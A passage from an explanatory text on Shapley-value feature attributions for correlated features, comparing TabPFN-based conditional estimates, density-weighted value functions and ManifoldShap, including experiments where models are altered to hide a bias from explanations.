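3. **Augmented:** also mark features as missing in the example rows, so that TabPFN has examples of the same gaps.

They first used simulated data with eight features, for which they could calculate the exact conditional values. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did best when the data were normal, but became notably worse when the data had a different distribution. TabPFN was the best of the methods that predict the output directly, and it beat the generative models when neighboring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9.

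The separate design had the lowest error on three of five versions of real datasets. On the full abalone data, its error was 3.3 percent lower than that of the best earlier method, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though on faster hardware. It did worse when the explained model was built from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen describe the gap as marginal, but on the wine data TabPFN's error was at least 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separate random forests. The marginal rule, which ignores the relations between features, had an error of 0.145, so TabPFN was only slightly better.

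The direct design was among the worst everywhere. Olsen and Christensen think TabPFN's pretraining included few tables with whole columns missing. If so, the estimator has the same problem with unfamiliar missing inputs that the conditional rule is meant to avoid. The separate design avoids this problem but needs a run for every coalition. With 14 features, that meant over 16,000 runs, which took up to three days.

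### What a small estimation error does

As with inpainting, a poor estimate can bring unrealistic inputs back. Suppose a generator fills the absent feature in models A and B with the wrong sign a fraction e of the time. For the input (1, 1), the scores are then

φ₁ = ½ + e [f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1)] / 2

φ₂ = ½ − e [f(1, −1) − f(−1, 1)] / 2.

With e = 0, both models get (½, ½). With e = ½, the generator ignores the present feature, and the formula gives the marginal values. With an error rate of only 10 percent, the models again get different explanations, (0.6, 0.4) for A and (1, 0) for B. The gap is large because B's outputs on the impossible inputs are extreme.

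A surrogate avoids this error because it never runs the explained model on made-up inputs. But the explanation then comes from a second model, which has its own errors. Better estimation reduces these errors, but even exact conditional values give credit to x₂ in model A.

### Weighting outputs by how realistic the input is

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the combined inputs but makes the unrealistic ones count for little. Absent features take their values from a reference input x′, and the value function multiplies the model's output by the density p of the data at that point:

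v(S) = f(x_S, x′ for the rest) × p(x_S, x′ for the rest).

If the reference for models A and B is (−1, −1), the mixed inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have zero density, so their values are zero whatever the models output there. Each real point has a probability of ½, so the empty coalition has a value of −½ and the full one ½. The Shapley values are (½, ½) for both models, so x₂ again receives credit in model A.

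Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms. The axioms adapt familiar ones, such as linearity and symmetry, to cover the density as well as the model. They also require robustness, meaning that if |f₁ − f₂| × p is at most ε everywhere, the values for the two models differ by at most a constant times ε. A developer can then change the model freely where data are very rare without much effect on the explanation. The conditional rule fails this requirement because it divides by the density of the present features, which can be tiny.

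The drawback is that the scores explain f × p instead of f. They add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′). A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if it affects neither the model nor the density, so even a model with a constant output can have nonzero scores. Taufiq and colleagues give a more extreme example, with two independent, normally distributed features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x₁, so x₁ gets a score of zero although it is the only feature the model uses.

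The method needs density estimates only for combinations of the input and the reference. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real data from these combinations. If the classifier gives an input a probability o of being real, the estimated density is proportional to o/(1 − o). They keep o between 0.01 and 0.99, so even an impossible input has a small weight.

In one experiment, researchers trained a biased income model, then altered its outputs on unrealistic inputs to hide its use of sex, leaving over 99 percent of its test predictions unchanged. The marginal score for sex fell sharply and the conditional scores fell by more than half, but the density-weighted score fell only slightly.

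On ImageNet photographs, the density-weighted scores had a deletion area of 0.549, where lower is better, compared with 0.504 for ordinary Shapley values with a fixed reference and 0.556 for conditional values. They came first on deletion only when the test measured f × p, the quantity they explain, with 0.207 against 0.270 and 0.348. They did come first on Sensitivity-N, which masks random sets of pixels, though all the correlations were below 0.2.

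### Leaving out combinations outside the data

Taufiq and colleagues keep the model's output as it is and restrict where the calculation may run the model. They choose a region Z that represents realistic data, such as all points with a density above some limit. Their method, ManifoldShap, combines rows as the marginal rule does, discards the combinations outside Z and averages the rest:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X for the rest) × 1_Z] / P(combined row is in Z),

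where 1_Z is 1 for a combined row inside Z and 0 otherwise. (This is the version for Janzing and colleagues' setting, in which changing one input leaves the others alone.)

Several properties follow:

- **Linearity** always holds.
- **Efficiency** holds in a modified form: the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output within Z.
- **Symmetry** holds if the model, the density and Z all treat the two features alike.
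- **Robustness** holds for changes outside Z, which have no effect. If a change within Z is never larger than δ, no coalition's value changes by more than δ.
- **Zero credit for an ignored feature** is guaranteed if Z allows each feature its own range, whatever the others are, and the ignored feature always stays within its range.

The last condition usually fails for correlated features, because the realistic values of one depend on the value of the other. For models A and B, Z contains only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the calculation discards both impossible inputs and gives each model scores of (½, ½). Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that with a narrow Z, the scores describe what the model uses less accurately. A larger Z brings the scores closer to the marginal values but includes more unusual inputs.

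The method needs only a classifier that detects whether a combined row lies in Z, which is easier to train than a generator. But when few combined rows are realistic, the method discards most of the rows it draws. If one row in a thousand passes, 1,000 draws leave about one to average.

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on a model that outputs x₁, which has a correlation of 0.85 with x₂. They then altered the model to depend strongly on x₂ outside a region containing 99.9 percent of the data. The table shows how often each rule gave x₂ the larger score in 500 explanations.

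| Value function | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |

They also built classifiers for two datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on crime in US communities. On realistic inputs, the classifiers used only race (for communities, the white share of the population). Outside Z, they used two made-up features that correlated with it. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most of the 500 explanations for each dataset and never ranked a made-up feature first. The marginal, conditional and density-weighted rules ranked a made-up feature first more often than race.

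The test favored ManifoldShap because the classifiers changed their behavior at the edge of the same region Z that the explanation used. Someone trying to hide a bias could choose a different boundary, and Taufiq and colleagues concede that changes within Z can still alter the scores considerably. They also measured errors against the marginal values of the original models, thereby assuming that an explanation should show what the function depends on.
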